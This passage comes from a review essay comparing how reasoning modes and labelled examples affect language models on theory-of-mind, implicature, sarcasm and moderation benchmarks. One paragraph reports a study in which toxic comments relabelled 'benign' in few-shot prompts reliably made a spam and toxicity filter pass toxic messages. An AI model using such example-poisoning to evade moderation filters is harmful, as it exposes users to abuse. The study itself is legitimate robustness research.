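The cap experiment fits this explanation well. When a model reached the cap, the experimenters ended its thinking and made it answer, so it always had a chance to be right, whereas the uncapped model may have run out of space. The score of 70.6% is also almost 15 points higher than Qwen3-8B's score with thinking off, so thinking seems to have helped this model considerably on HiToM as long as it got to answer. Qwen3-32B did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens, nearly the whole limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its long thinking was harmful.

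The same problem has turned up elsewhere. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) switched on thinking for Qwen3 models without raising the token limit, and scores fell on three of six datasets. The paper attributes the drop mostly to models reaching the limit before they had answered.

The drop in o3's score is better evidence of harm, if o3 had room to finish. If the token limit also covered its hidden reasoning, high effort could have left too little room for an answer. Some of the errors were certainly reasoning mistakes, though. Gong and colleagues read incorrect traces and found models that had updated a character's belief after the character left the room, or had treated a character's claim as fact. They do not report how common each error was. Running the same questions with a limit of, say, 16,000 tokens would show how much of the effect remains.

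Length limits helped less on ToMATO's conversations. A cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its 73.2% with thinking off. Qwen3-8B's thinking was stopped when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time, since the word often marks the start of another round of checking. This raised its score from 64.8% to 70.0%, still slightly below its 70.5% with no thinking.

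### Answer options and shorter traces

Gong and colleagues also removed the 15 answer options from HiToM and had the models name the location themselves. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with thinking on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The traces suggest that the first two improved because they followed the events in order, whereas with options in the prompt they often tried to justify each one in turn. Part of the gain may also come from fewer responses hitting the token limit, since going through 15 options uses up tokens.

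This led to a method that hides the answer options until the model has finished reasoning. It improved scores on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks. A question about where a pepper is has only one answer, but a manager might nod for many reasons, and a model that reasons without seeing the options can settle on a reason that isn't listed. Options can also make a test too easy. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that models can solve many theory-of-mind tests using simple shortcuts.

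Short reasoning traces helped models that did not otherwise reason. A chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. The starting scores are lower than the 69.4% and 58.6% in the main results, and Gong and colleagues do not explain the difference. Against the main results, the gains are only 2.9 and 6.1 points.

Gong and colleagues also compared which questions Qwen3-32B got right in each mode. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, it answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. Picking the better mode for each question would give 146 correct answers, or 61%, compared with 45% for thinking alone. They conclude that models should adapt their thinking to the question. However, no one has a reliable way to pick the mode in advance, and two runs with slightly different wording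 might also disagree on many hard questions.

Higher scores than these are now possible on HiToM. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a method in which the model reconstructs the characters' nested perspectives. Using this method, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, scored between 98.5% and 100% on 400 HiToM questions.

### Familiar stories with a change

Results on shorter stories are more favourable to thinking. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to standard false-belief stories made GPT-3 fail them. To find out whether newer models handle such changes better, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on the same kinds of change for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested four reasoning models, and ran one of them, Claude, with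 thinking on and off.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. He then looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the experimenters asked why, it changed its answer to toys, since Jake had put them there himself.

An answer like this earned half marks, and a correct answer with correct reasoning earned full marks. Claude averaged 0.71 over the 14 questions with thinking on and 0.50 with it off. It scored zero on four of the questions in both modes. On the other ten, it had a perfect score with thinking and averaged 0.70 without.

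De Haan and colleagues interpret this as a gain in robustness, meaning that the model reaches a correct answer more reliably when the wording is odd, and not as evidence of a new ability. The shoe-box story supports this interpretation, because Claude could find the right answer without a thinking phase but needed a second question. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only fourteen questions about seven stories, and a few different answers would change the result considerably. The classic false-belief stories could not show a benefit, because Claude got everything right in both modes.

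The four questions that Claude failed came from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. Adu then comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. With thinking on, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. Every model scored zero on this story. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find it easy because they picture the room. The models may also have treated the story as a famous test and given that test's usual answer, as they did with the disguised puzzles of Gema and colleagues. In either case, Claude's written reasoning developed a wrong reading of the scene instead of correcting it.

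The same paper reproduces benchmark scores that Hyunwoo Kim and co-authors published in 2025. One benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, has some stories in which the character is mistaken and others in which the character is right. These are the scores for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Effort | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
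| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect at spotting mistaken beliefs, but apparently by answering as if nearly everyone were mistaken. The average score does not show this, and a test with only false-belief stories would have shown a gain of 37 points. The larger o1 did not follow this pattern. Its score on true beliefs rose from 37.0% at low effort to 49.0% at high effort, while its score on false beliefs stayed close to 100%. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, still did better on true beliefs, scoring 80.5%.

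De Haan and colleagues and Gong and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that thinking usually helps with simple questions about one person's belief. They disagree about the deeply nested beliefs in HiToM, where the token limit makes the drops in performance hard to interpret.

### "Some", "or" and the literal reading

People often mean more than they literally say. Someone who says "some students passed" usually implies that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. Likewise, "you can have soup or salad" usually implies that you can't have both. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

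*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how thinking affects these two inferences. A typical question gives the sentence "Some boys play" and asks whether the model would conclude that the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading, which includes the implied meaning, and "no" is the literal one. The researchers tested 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones. They kept each model's weights fixed, varied the amount of thinking and recorded how often the model chose the pragmatic reading. Uncapped thinking could run to 8,192 tokens, four times the limit in Gong and colleagues' experiments. The scores exclude responses that did not commit to an answer.

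| Model and comparison | Change for "some" | Change for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | −51.3 points | −46.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low → high effort | −30.8 points | −24.7 points |
| GPT-5, minimal → high effort | −20.6 points | −18.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowest → highest setting | +21.2 points | +10.6 points |

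Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one became more literal only when the answers were "yes" and "no". DeepSeek-V4 is among the exceptions, with a rise for "some" of 8.9 points in its Pro version and 16.9 in its Flash version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase for "or" was not statistically significant, and the results changed direction when the question offered three options without a yes or no, so the effect of thinking on this model is unclear.

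Two theories of how people understand implied meaning lead to opposite predictions for models. In the first theory, working out an implied meaning takes effort, so a model that reasons more should find it more often. In the second, listeners who hear "some" assume "not all" by default, and drop that assumption if the context or a check of the literal meaning goes against it. A model that used its reasoning for such checks would become more literal.

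To see where the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut off each trace at several points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" in 35.8% of cases with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% at the end of the trace. In about two thirds of traces, the model gave the pragmatic answer at some early point and the literal one at the end. This matches the second theory, in which the model considers "not all" but rejects it after finding that "some" does not strictly entail it. Qwen3-32B's rate fell without rising first. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off traces shows which answer a partial trace leads to, but does not identify the mechanism inside the model.

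Training also affects how often a model gives pragmatic answers without thinking. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, the share fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of long reasoning. But in a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9%, so learning from such traces does not always make a model more literal.

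Neither reading of "some" is wrong, so these results show a change in interpretation, not necessarily a loss of skill. Asking what the model would "conclude" could also lead it to apply a strict standard, and so could asking whether the inference follows from the sentence, as in the three-option version.

Models may give the "not all" answer without much understanding of the speaker. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models about such statements without showing them what the speaker had said. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still chose the "not all" belief every time. If a model gives this answer by default, thinking may just override the default. Even so, when a user writes "some of the tests failed", an assistant serves them poorly if it treats whether all of them failed as an open question.

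For questions about "some" and "or", Kou and colleagues tried taking the answer from the first 128 tokens of the reasoning trace. On one set of these questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, but the model still gave the literal answer most of the time. They describe this remedy as exploratory.

### Meaning that depends on the situation

Other implied meanings depend on the situation rather than on a particular word. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?", the reply "I wore gloves" means no, but only because of the question. Thinking tended to help with meanings of this kind. Kou and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers called Circa and by 10.7 points on figurative language. A 6.5-point gain on another set of indirect answers was not statistically significant. None of the 14 models they tested on Circa got significantly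 worse with thinking on.

A veiled threat such as "Nice shop, it would be a shame if it burned down" is probably more like the remark about gloves than like "some boys play". The words alone are harmless, and the reader has to work out why anyone would say them to a shopkeeper. This gives some reason to expect thinking to help with veiled threats, although none of these experiments included any.

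Real conversations remain difficult for models. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implied meanings, each with a follow-up remark that takes the meaning back. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, implying that Bo could do it. Aya then adds that Cai must have dealt with that by now. A model has to recognise the implied meaning and then become less confident of it after the second remark.

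Qwen3-32B with thinking on had the best overall score on this combined test. It succeeded on 76% of the invented conversations and 40% of the real ones, compared with 90% and 72% for people. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no thinking mode, was the best model at recognising implied meanings in real conversations, scoring 60% compared with 78% for people. All the other models, including Qwen3-32B with thinking on, did worse than chance on this task.

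The scores for closed models need some caution because the experimenters estimated each model's confidence from ten answers and counted a success only if confidence fell after the second remark. A model that gave the same answer all ten times both before and after the remark would fail, even if it had become slightly less sure.

### Sarcasm

*SarcasmBench* (2024) compared direct, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on six datasets and found chain-of-thought prompting less effective for sarcasm than it is for mathematics. Its proposed explanation is that people recognise sarcasm intuitively and as a whole, without logical steps.

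In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with four prompting methods. Some take the model through steps in order, while others have it combine cues without a fixed order. If sarcasm resists step-by-step analysis, the ordered prompts should do worse. With GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, however, the best methods were a "chain of contradiction" and a "graph of cues", with an improvement of 3.5% across four benchmarks. A prompt built around contradiction tells the model to look for the clash between what somebody says and what they mean, so the gain may come from this hint as much as from the steps. The result is therefore little evidence of what an open-ended instruction to reason would do.

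A story used by de Haan and colleagues shows how written reasoning can lead a model to miss sarcasm. A boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when a pack of flour falls out of a cupboard and bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had looked only at the clean part of the kitchen. With thinking off, it got full marks on the sarcasm stories. This is only one error on one story, but Claude's explanation was possible, and it had to write quite a lot to reach it.

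Newer thinking models still score lower than simple classifiers trained to detect sarcasm. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested several models that take sound and video as well as text. Among those not trained for the task, Qwen3-Omni-30B with thinking scored highest, with a macro F1 of 63.1% on the MUStARD++ dataset. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier that learns from labelled examples, reached 70.1%. The other models without task-specific training scored between 50.1% and 57.6%, but at least one was much smaller, so the thinking model's lead may be due as much to size as to thinking.

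## Judging posts against moderation rules

A moderation model has to understand what a post means and then apply a written policy to it. In some systems, the model also has to list every rule that the post breaks.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 13,371 pairs of Reddit comments from 1,989 communities. In each pair, a moderator ruled against one comment and took no action on the other. For each comment, the model receives the community's rules and picks the one that the comment breaks, or "No rules broken".

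Whether a post breaks the rules depends as much on the community's rules as on the post's words. An insult about somebody's looks is welcome in r/RoastMe, where people ask for them, and breaks the rules almost everywhere else. Even within one community, several rules can seem to fit the same post. During an argument about a hotel in Santa Monica, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and then insulted Dell. GPT-5.2 reasonably chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had applied a narrower rule against calling people paid shills.

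### The case for reasoning first

People who want models to reason before moderating usually want them to catch implicit hate, which is hostility without slurs or threats. Kath and colleagues argue that older classifiers catch insults but miss sarcasm, cultural context and dog whistles (phrases whose hostile meaning only some readers recognise). A large language model can read the policy and reason about why somebody wrote the post. Because this is slow and expensive, they propose using smaller models to screen most posts and the large model for unclear cases.

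Suppose someone comments on a photograph of litter, "Funny how the park was always clean before the new families moved in." No single word is offensive. A model that reasons first could write that "funny how" hints at a cause, so the comment blames the new families for the litter and implies that they are dirty. If "the new families" means immigrants, the comment demeans people for their origin. Writing out the implication gives the model an explicit statement to compare with the policy.

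The last step depends on who the families are, and the comment alone does not settle that. They may be immigrants, or people of all backgrounds who bought homes on a new estate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) makes the related point that a model needs a lot of outside knowledge to recognize coded hate, because it has to connect an apparently harmless or even nonsensical remark with the event and the group behind it.

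Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MCoT*, fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with and without reasoning traces on posts that combine text and images. Accuracy on a set of hateful memes rose from 73.8% without traces to 77.7% with them, and two other datasets showed gains of about three points. The version with traces also learned to use a caption, a list of objects and text extracted from the image, so this extra information may account for some of the improvement.

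In one of its traces, the model recognised that the building in a meme was a Nazi crematorium, which made the joke about smoke hateful. It also explained the joke's wording, which seems to be about blowing smoke rings, as a euphemism for urination. Despite this mistake, the verdict was right because the model had identified the building.

### Several violations in one post

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on two moderation tasks, and ran two of them both with and without thinking. In the first task, a model has to list every violation in a post, choosing from 12 categories such as insult, religion and drug abuse. Of the 1,400 posts, 420 are harmless. Among the other 980, 81% break at least two rules, partly because the researchers used Grok-3 to merge short texts on related topics into single posts.

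Besides macro F1, they report micro F1, which pools all the labels, so common categories affect the score most. They also report coverage, the average share of a harmful post's correct labels that the model finds. If a post is both racist and violent and the model lists only the racism, its coverage for that post is 0.5.

Most models did well on common violations and badly on rare ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a micro F1 of 0.79 but a macro F1 of 0.54. One post stereotypes white Americans as people who run dog fights to pay for drugs. The correct labels are race and drug abuse, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed only race.

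Dong and colleagues ran two models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, both with thinking on and with thinking off. The prompt asked for the labels first and then a reason of up to 20 words, so with thinking off, the reason came too late to affect the labels. The table also includes the second task, in which the rules change from one setting to another.

| | DeepSeek-v3.1, thinking off → on | GLM-4.5, thinking off → on |
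|---|---|---|
| Listing violations: micro F1 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
| Listing violations: macro F1 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Listing violations: coverage | 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Listing violations: safety accuracy | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Changing rules: average F1 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Seconds per post | 9.7 → 70.0 | 4.6 → 11.2 |
| Tokens per post | 592 → 1,936 | 629 → 1,251 |

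Thinking made both models worse at listing violations. Dong and colleagues suggest that they overthought the task and drifted away from the literal instructions.

The paper defines safety accuracy as the share of harmless posts that a model lets through. However, the more precise figures in its appendix match whole numbers of posts out of 1,400, not 420, so the measure is probably the share of all posts that the model correctly sorted into harmful and harmless. If so, DeepSeek with thinking on still sorted about 94% of posts correctly, and the decline was mainly in its list of reasons. Perhaps it named only what each post was chiefly about, whereas the task rewards going through all 12 categories.

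The size of DeepSeek's loss is uncertain because DeepSeek-v3.1 also helped to write the answer key. It labelled the posts alongside Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and humans decided the labels only for the 30% of posts on which all three models disagreed. If DeepSeek did its labelling with thinking off, the key partly consists of its own direct answers, and turning thinking on could lower its score just by changing those answers.

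GLM-4.5 was not on the committee, so it gives the safer estimate. Its macro F1 fell by 0.06, compared with 0.10 for DeepSeek, and its coverage fell by 0.06, compared with 0.23. Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o answers without thinking first, which may bias the key toward labels given that way.

Some of the labels are also questionable. One antisemitic joke contains an explicit sexual phrase, but the answer key lists its violations as religion and gender. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered religion and sexual content, which seems at least as good.

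### Rules that change with the setting

In the second task, models judge 2,000 posts under four sets of rules. Each set allows anything it does not forbid, however unpleasant.

| Setting | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|
| Live comments on a news broadcast | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class; immoral behaviour |
| Live chat at an esports event | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination against disabled people |
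| Reviews on a shopping site | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate based on nationality or sexual orientation |
| Discussion on a coding site | Prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance; all hate |

One post says that Nick, as a millennial, can't deal with people unless it's on a phone. The esports rules allow prejudice about age, so the post should stay up. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it up, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged it, citing prejudice against millennials. R1 always reasons before it answers, so written reasoning does not guarantee that a model checks the rules.

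The models mostly erred by flagging too many posts. With thinking off, DeepSeek-v3.1's precision averaged 0.44, so more than half of its flags were wrong. Combined with its F1 of 0.60, this implies it caught roughly nine in ten real violations. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping site, where the rules forbid all insults, and 0.51 in the esports chat, where they allow most trash talk.

Thinking raised DeepSeek's average F1 on this task from 0.60 to 0.65. Dong and colleagues understate this result, writing in the main text that thinking adds delay "without performance gains" and in an appendix that its benefit on this task is marginal and inconsistent. The benefit was inconsistent, since GLM-4.5's score fell from 0.57 to 0.55, but "marginal" is harder to defend, because DeepSeek's gain is larger than the 0.034 it got from two solved examples, which they count as an improvement.

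They also recommend turning thinking off for rule-based moderation, although this is the task that tests whether a model follows its given rules. DeepSeek's place on the committee cannot easily explain the gain either, because the same committee labelled this task, and an answer key that favoured direct answers would have made thinking look worse.

A gain here makes sense because the task resembles the earlier example of the dog groomer's address, where a post looks like a violation but the rules allow it. Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the highest average F1. All three normally reason before answering, though they differ from the other models in many other ways.

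DeepSeek's extra minute per post would be a problem in practice because two of the four settings are live. In an esports chat, for example, people will already have read the message after 70 seconds.

### Hostility phrased as reasonable argument

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested the kind of post for which reasoning should help most. They took 4,745 openly hateful posts, identified the hostile conclusion of each, and had DeepSeek-V3.1 construct a polite argument leading to it. The new text contains a widely shared belief and a claim about the target group, and the reader has to supply the connecting premise and the conclusion.

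They then made two further versions of each argument. One replaces the name of the group with a vague reference, and the other turns the argument into a social media post with disclaimers and hints. For example, one original post threatens to set fire to a Muslim woman's headscarf. In the polite version, the writer says that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and that several have rejected headscarves. In the social media version, the writer says they have nothing against anyone's beliefs but finds it "telling" that schools keep banning certain religious garments.

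The table shows the share of posts each model flagged as hateful. The average covers all 12 systems, including older classifiers and guard models.

| Model | Open hate | Polite argument | Vague about the group | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
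| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Su and colleagues note that gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and conclude that generic chain-of-thought reasoning is not enough for this kind of hate. But GPT-5 mini also reasons by default, and it scored highest on the most heavily disguised posts, so the results show no clear pattern for reasoning models.

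These scores also don't count false alarms, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. In a smaller test, Su and colleagues added arguments with the same structure but friendly conclusions. GPT-5 mini was right 72.6% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and gpt-oss 55.1%. Gemma was not in this test, and its high detection rates may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything about a minority.

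Another experiment by Su and colleagues comes closer to testing whether models should reason before judging. They added the missing premise to the prompt, such as "this group harms our community". Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the most disguised posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Adding the general principle behind the argument as well, such as that society should control whatever causes harm, raised it to 94.2%. They infer that models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it.

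This is good evidence that the premise matters, but it does not show that a model would find the premise by reasoning. Su and colleagues derived the premise from a conclusion they already knew was hostile, so it added information about the correct label to the prompt, which a model's own reasoning trace cannot do. For the remark about the park, a model could just as easily write the innocent premise that more residents produce more litter. A fairer test would have the model write its own premises for hostile and innocent posts, then count the hateful posts it caught and the innocent posts it wrongly flagged.

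People also found the disguised posts hard to judge. Three annotators checked 500 of the arguments in every version. By majority vote, they could infer a hostile view from 85% of the polite arguments but only 64% of the posts with disclaimers and hints. About a third of the verdicts counted as misses on those posts may therefore be reasonable. Many people would read the remark about religious garments as a political opinion, and policy writers would have to decide whether it counts as hate.

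### Models that answer without deliberating

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that make judgements without written reasoning. They read instructions in ordinary language but don't write any text, returning only a choice from a list or a probability. "System One" is a psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement.

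Their experiments on the *PluRule* comments allow a rough comparison with a reasoning model. All the systems in the table received the comment and the community's rules. In the last row, Jev also received the moderators' decisions on five similar comments from the same community.

| System | Correct overall | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments let through |
|---|---|---|---|
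| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 54.1% | 40.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev | 52.0% | 36.9% | 67.0% |
| Jev with five past decisions | 56.4% | 43.9% | 68.9% |

With similar information, GPT-5.2 scored two or three points higher than Jev. Raising its effort from low to high added only 0.9 points, whereas the past decisions added 4.4 points to Jev's score. Extra information also helped GPT-5.2, which reached almost 58% at high effort when it could also see the discussion and the original post. Laya scored below 50% with or without past decisions.

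The prompts for GPT-5.2 and Jev were not identical, so a gap of two or three points could have other causes. Kachwala and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, one trained to think and one not. When the models saw only the comment and the rules, the thinking version scored between 4 and 12 points lower, depending on the model's size. This is weak evidence that thinking hurts, because the two versions had different training and the non-thinking versions scored close to 50%, which is what a model that never flags anything would get. The thinking versions may have scored lower because they flagged more comments and often chose the wrong rule.

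GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with the kind of rule. With full context, it was right 69% of the time on comments from the pairs about civility and 63% on those about self-promotion, but only 44% on those about relevance and 43% on those about low-effort comments. Jev, which does not deliberate, was less accurate on much the same rules. Across 27 kinds of rule, the correlation between the two models' difficulty rankings was about 0.84.

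Both models probably did poorly on the hard rules mainly because they lacked knowledge of how each community applies them. "No low-effort comments" can mean very different things in a forum for jokes and one for historians, and a model can't work out local practice from the rule's wording, however long it reasons. GPT-5.2 didn't pull ahead on the hard rules, as it should have if the main obstacle were a lack of reasoning.

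Mazzoni and Failla found that past decisions helped Jev on other data too. On sentences tested against 41 of Facebook's hate-speech policies, Jev identified the right outcome 29.4% of the time from the written policies alone and 51.6% with five past decisions added. On posts from the social network Bluesky, adding similar labelled posts raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. On offensive tweets, adding them slightly lowered its accuracy, from 74.4% to 73.5%, and the best version of Detoxify, an older specialised classifier, reached 81.0%. These tests show that a model can moderate usefully without writing out its reasoning. They don't show whether reasoning would have improved the results, because they included no reasoning model working from the same information.

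### Which posts and rules reward a trace

Written reasoning is most likely to help when a rule has exceptions or allows something that models tend to flag, because the model can use it to check its first reaction against the text of the rule. DeepSeek's improvement under changing rules supports this, but GLM-4.5 did slightly worse with it, so a platform should test its own model before accepting the extra time that reasoning takes.

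Written reasoning helps much less with open abuse, such as the explicit insult discussed earlier. If a post may break several rules, open-ended reasoning can even hurt. A prompt that goes through the categories one by one may be safer, because it doesn't leave the model to choose which violations to mention.

It is harder to predict whether a reasoning trace will help with implied hostility. It should help if the model can infer the missing premise from the post and what it already knows, as with a widely used dog whistle. But the model needs to look up new slang or a reference to last week's news. When Dong and colleagues gave Kimi K2 web search, its macro F1 for listing violations rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The gain was small, but thinking lowered the same measure for both models they tested.

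None of these benchmarks tested the same model with and without reasoning on implied hostility and also counted how often it wrongly flagged innocent posts that look similar. Without that test, the case for reasoning about implicit hate rests mostly on a plausible argument and on premises that researchers supplied. A platform that uses reasoning traces for such posts should therefore check how the traces affect the model's judgments of remarks like the one about the park when the writer meant no hostility.

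## Adding labelled examples to the prompt

A written rule leaves room for interpretation, even if it is long. "No crude comments" could cover fart jokes and swearing, or only insults. Labelled examples can show what the rule covers by giving the model decided cases to compare with a new message.

Labelled examples also show the model what form its answer should take. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, had models sort news articles into seven topics. Mistral 7B was right 6.9% of the time without examples and 54.4% with them. Random guessing would score about 14%, so without examples the model was probably not giving its answers in the required form.

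The mix of labels also suggests how common each one is, which can mislead. A prompt with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples misrepresents a platform where one post in forty is harmful. If most of the examples have the same label, a model may favour that label. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, found that Llama 3.1 8B was unstable at spam detection when its examples were the messages most similar to the one under review, whatever their labels. Balancing the labels largely fixed the instability.

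Models can also lean towards the label of the last example in the prompt, which researchers noticed in GPT-3 in 2021. Running the same examples in several orders shows whether a model does this. A model may also copy an example's answer because its wording or picture looks similar to the new case. Using fewer examples may not prevent this. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), the first example alone caused 86 to 100% of the total drop in accuracy for three small models that read text and images.

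### Two examples and a crude joke

Suppose a hobby forum's rule is "Remove crude comments", and a member writes, "I sneezed during my wedding vows and farted loudly enough to wake the vicar." The table shows how two examples could settle the case either way.

| Examples in the prompt | Line they suggest | Verdict on the joke |
|---|---|---|
| "That curry went through me like a train": allow. "Dave smells like a blocked drain": remove. | Crude jokes are fine unless they insult another member. | Allow |
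| "That curry went through me like a train": remove. "I burnt the curry, so we had toast": allow. | Jokes about bodily functions are too crude. | Remove |

However, two examples can fit many different rules. The first pair also fits a rule against naming other members, so a model might remove "Dave told me a joke and I nearly wet myself." A third example that mentions Dave kindly, labelled "allow", would rule out that reading.

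Zhang and colleagues tested a similar shift with Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether users could choose what a filter blocks. They put examples from spam and film-review datasets in the prompt and added toxic comments labelled "benign". When there were few other examples, one or two of these comments made the model let toxic messages through. The effect weakened as the number of other examples grew, but four or more relabelled comments made it reliable again. When the instructions also said that toxic comments counted as benign, eight relabelled comments worked about 99% of the time, even alongside 128 other examples.

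### Policy and past decisions on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared moderation by written policy with moderation by example, using posts from Bluesky. It tested ten models both ways, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

The fullest policy prompt contained about 3,000 words of label descriptions, principles and detailed rules. The prompts with examples kept only the short label descriptions, because the examples took up so much space. These prompts added ten posts for each of nine violation labels, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, and ten safe posts. The experimenters chose the examples in three ways. They measured how similar posts were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns so that similar posts get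 similar lists.

| Selection | Which ten posts represent each label | False positive rate on random posts, ten models together |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any ten posts with that label | 17.2% |
| Prototypical | The ten closest to the average post with that label | 13.6% |
| Contextual | The ten most similar to the post under review | 28.7% |

Contextual examples make harmless posts look suspicious. Every post is shown with its closest matches under every violation label, so a close match is little evidence of a violation. For example, a holiday photo of someone in a swimsuit is shown with the ten most similar photos that Bluesky labelled "sexual". Majumdar and colleagues suggest that models matched superficial words and visual cues, though they did not test this explanation. For Gemma 3, false alarms in the sexual category rose from 30 with prototypical examples to 176 with contextual ones.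 Across all ten models, false alarms for rudeness rose from 523 to 1,247.

Prototypical examples stay the same for every post under review, so a harmless post will usually look less like them. They are probably also clearer cases than random examples. Human annotators judged about 16% of a sample of Bluesky's moderated posts safe, so a random selection is likely to include some doubtful decisions.

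Other features of the experiment probably added to the false alarms. The examples contained nine violations for every safe post, but only about 2.4% of the random posts were harmful. The safe examples came from organisations such as newspapers and universities, so a coarse but harmless personal post would match the violations more closely. The open models also judged each post in three separate calls that each covered some of the labels, and a post counted as harmful if any call flagged it. If each call independently flagged 5% of harmless posts, the combined false alarm rate would be about 14%.

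Similar examples can work well when they include both verdicts. Zhang and colleagues got their best spam results with similar examples balanced between spam and ordinary messages. Similar past decisions also helped Jev in Mazzoni and Failla's Reddit experiment, where the retrieved comments could presumably be either violations or acceptable.

For the strongest models on Bluesky, prototypical examples worked about as well as the full policy. These are the results on random posts:

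| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prototypical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, prototypical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prototypical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

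Labelled examples made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra catch more harmful posts but also raise more false alarms. Only about 24 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so Gemma 4's higher recall means it caught about six more of them.

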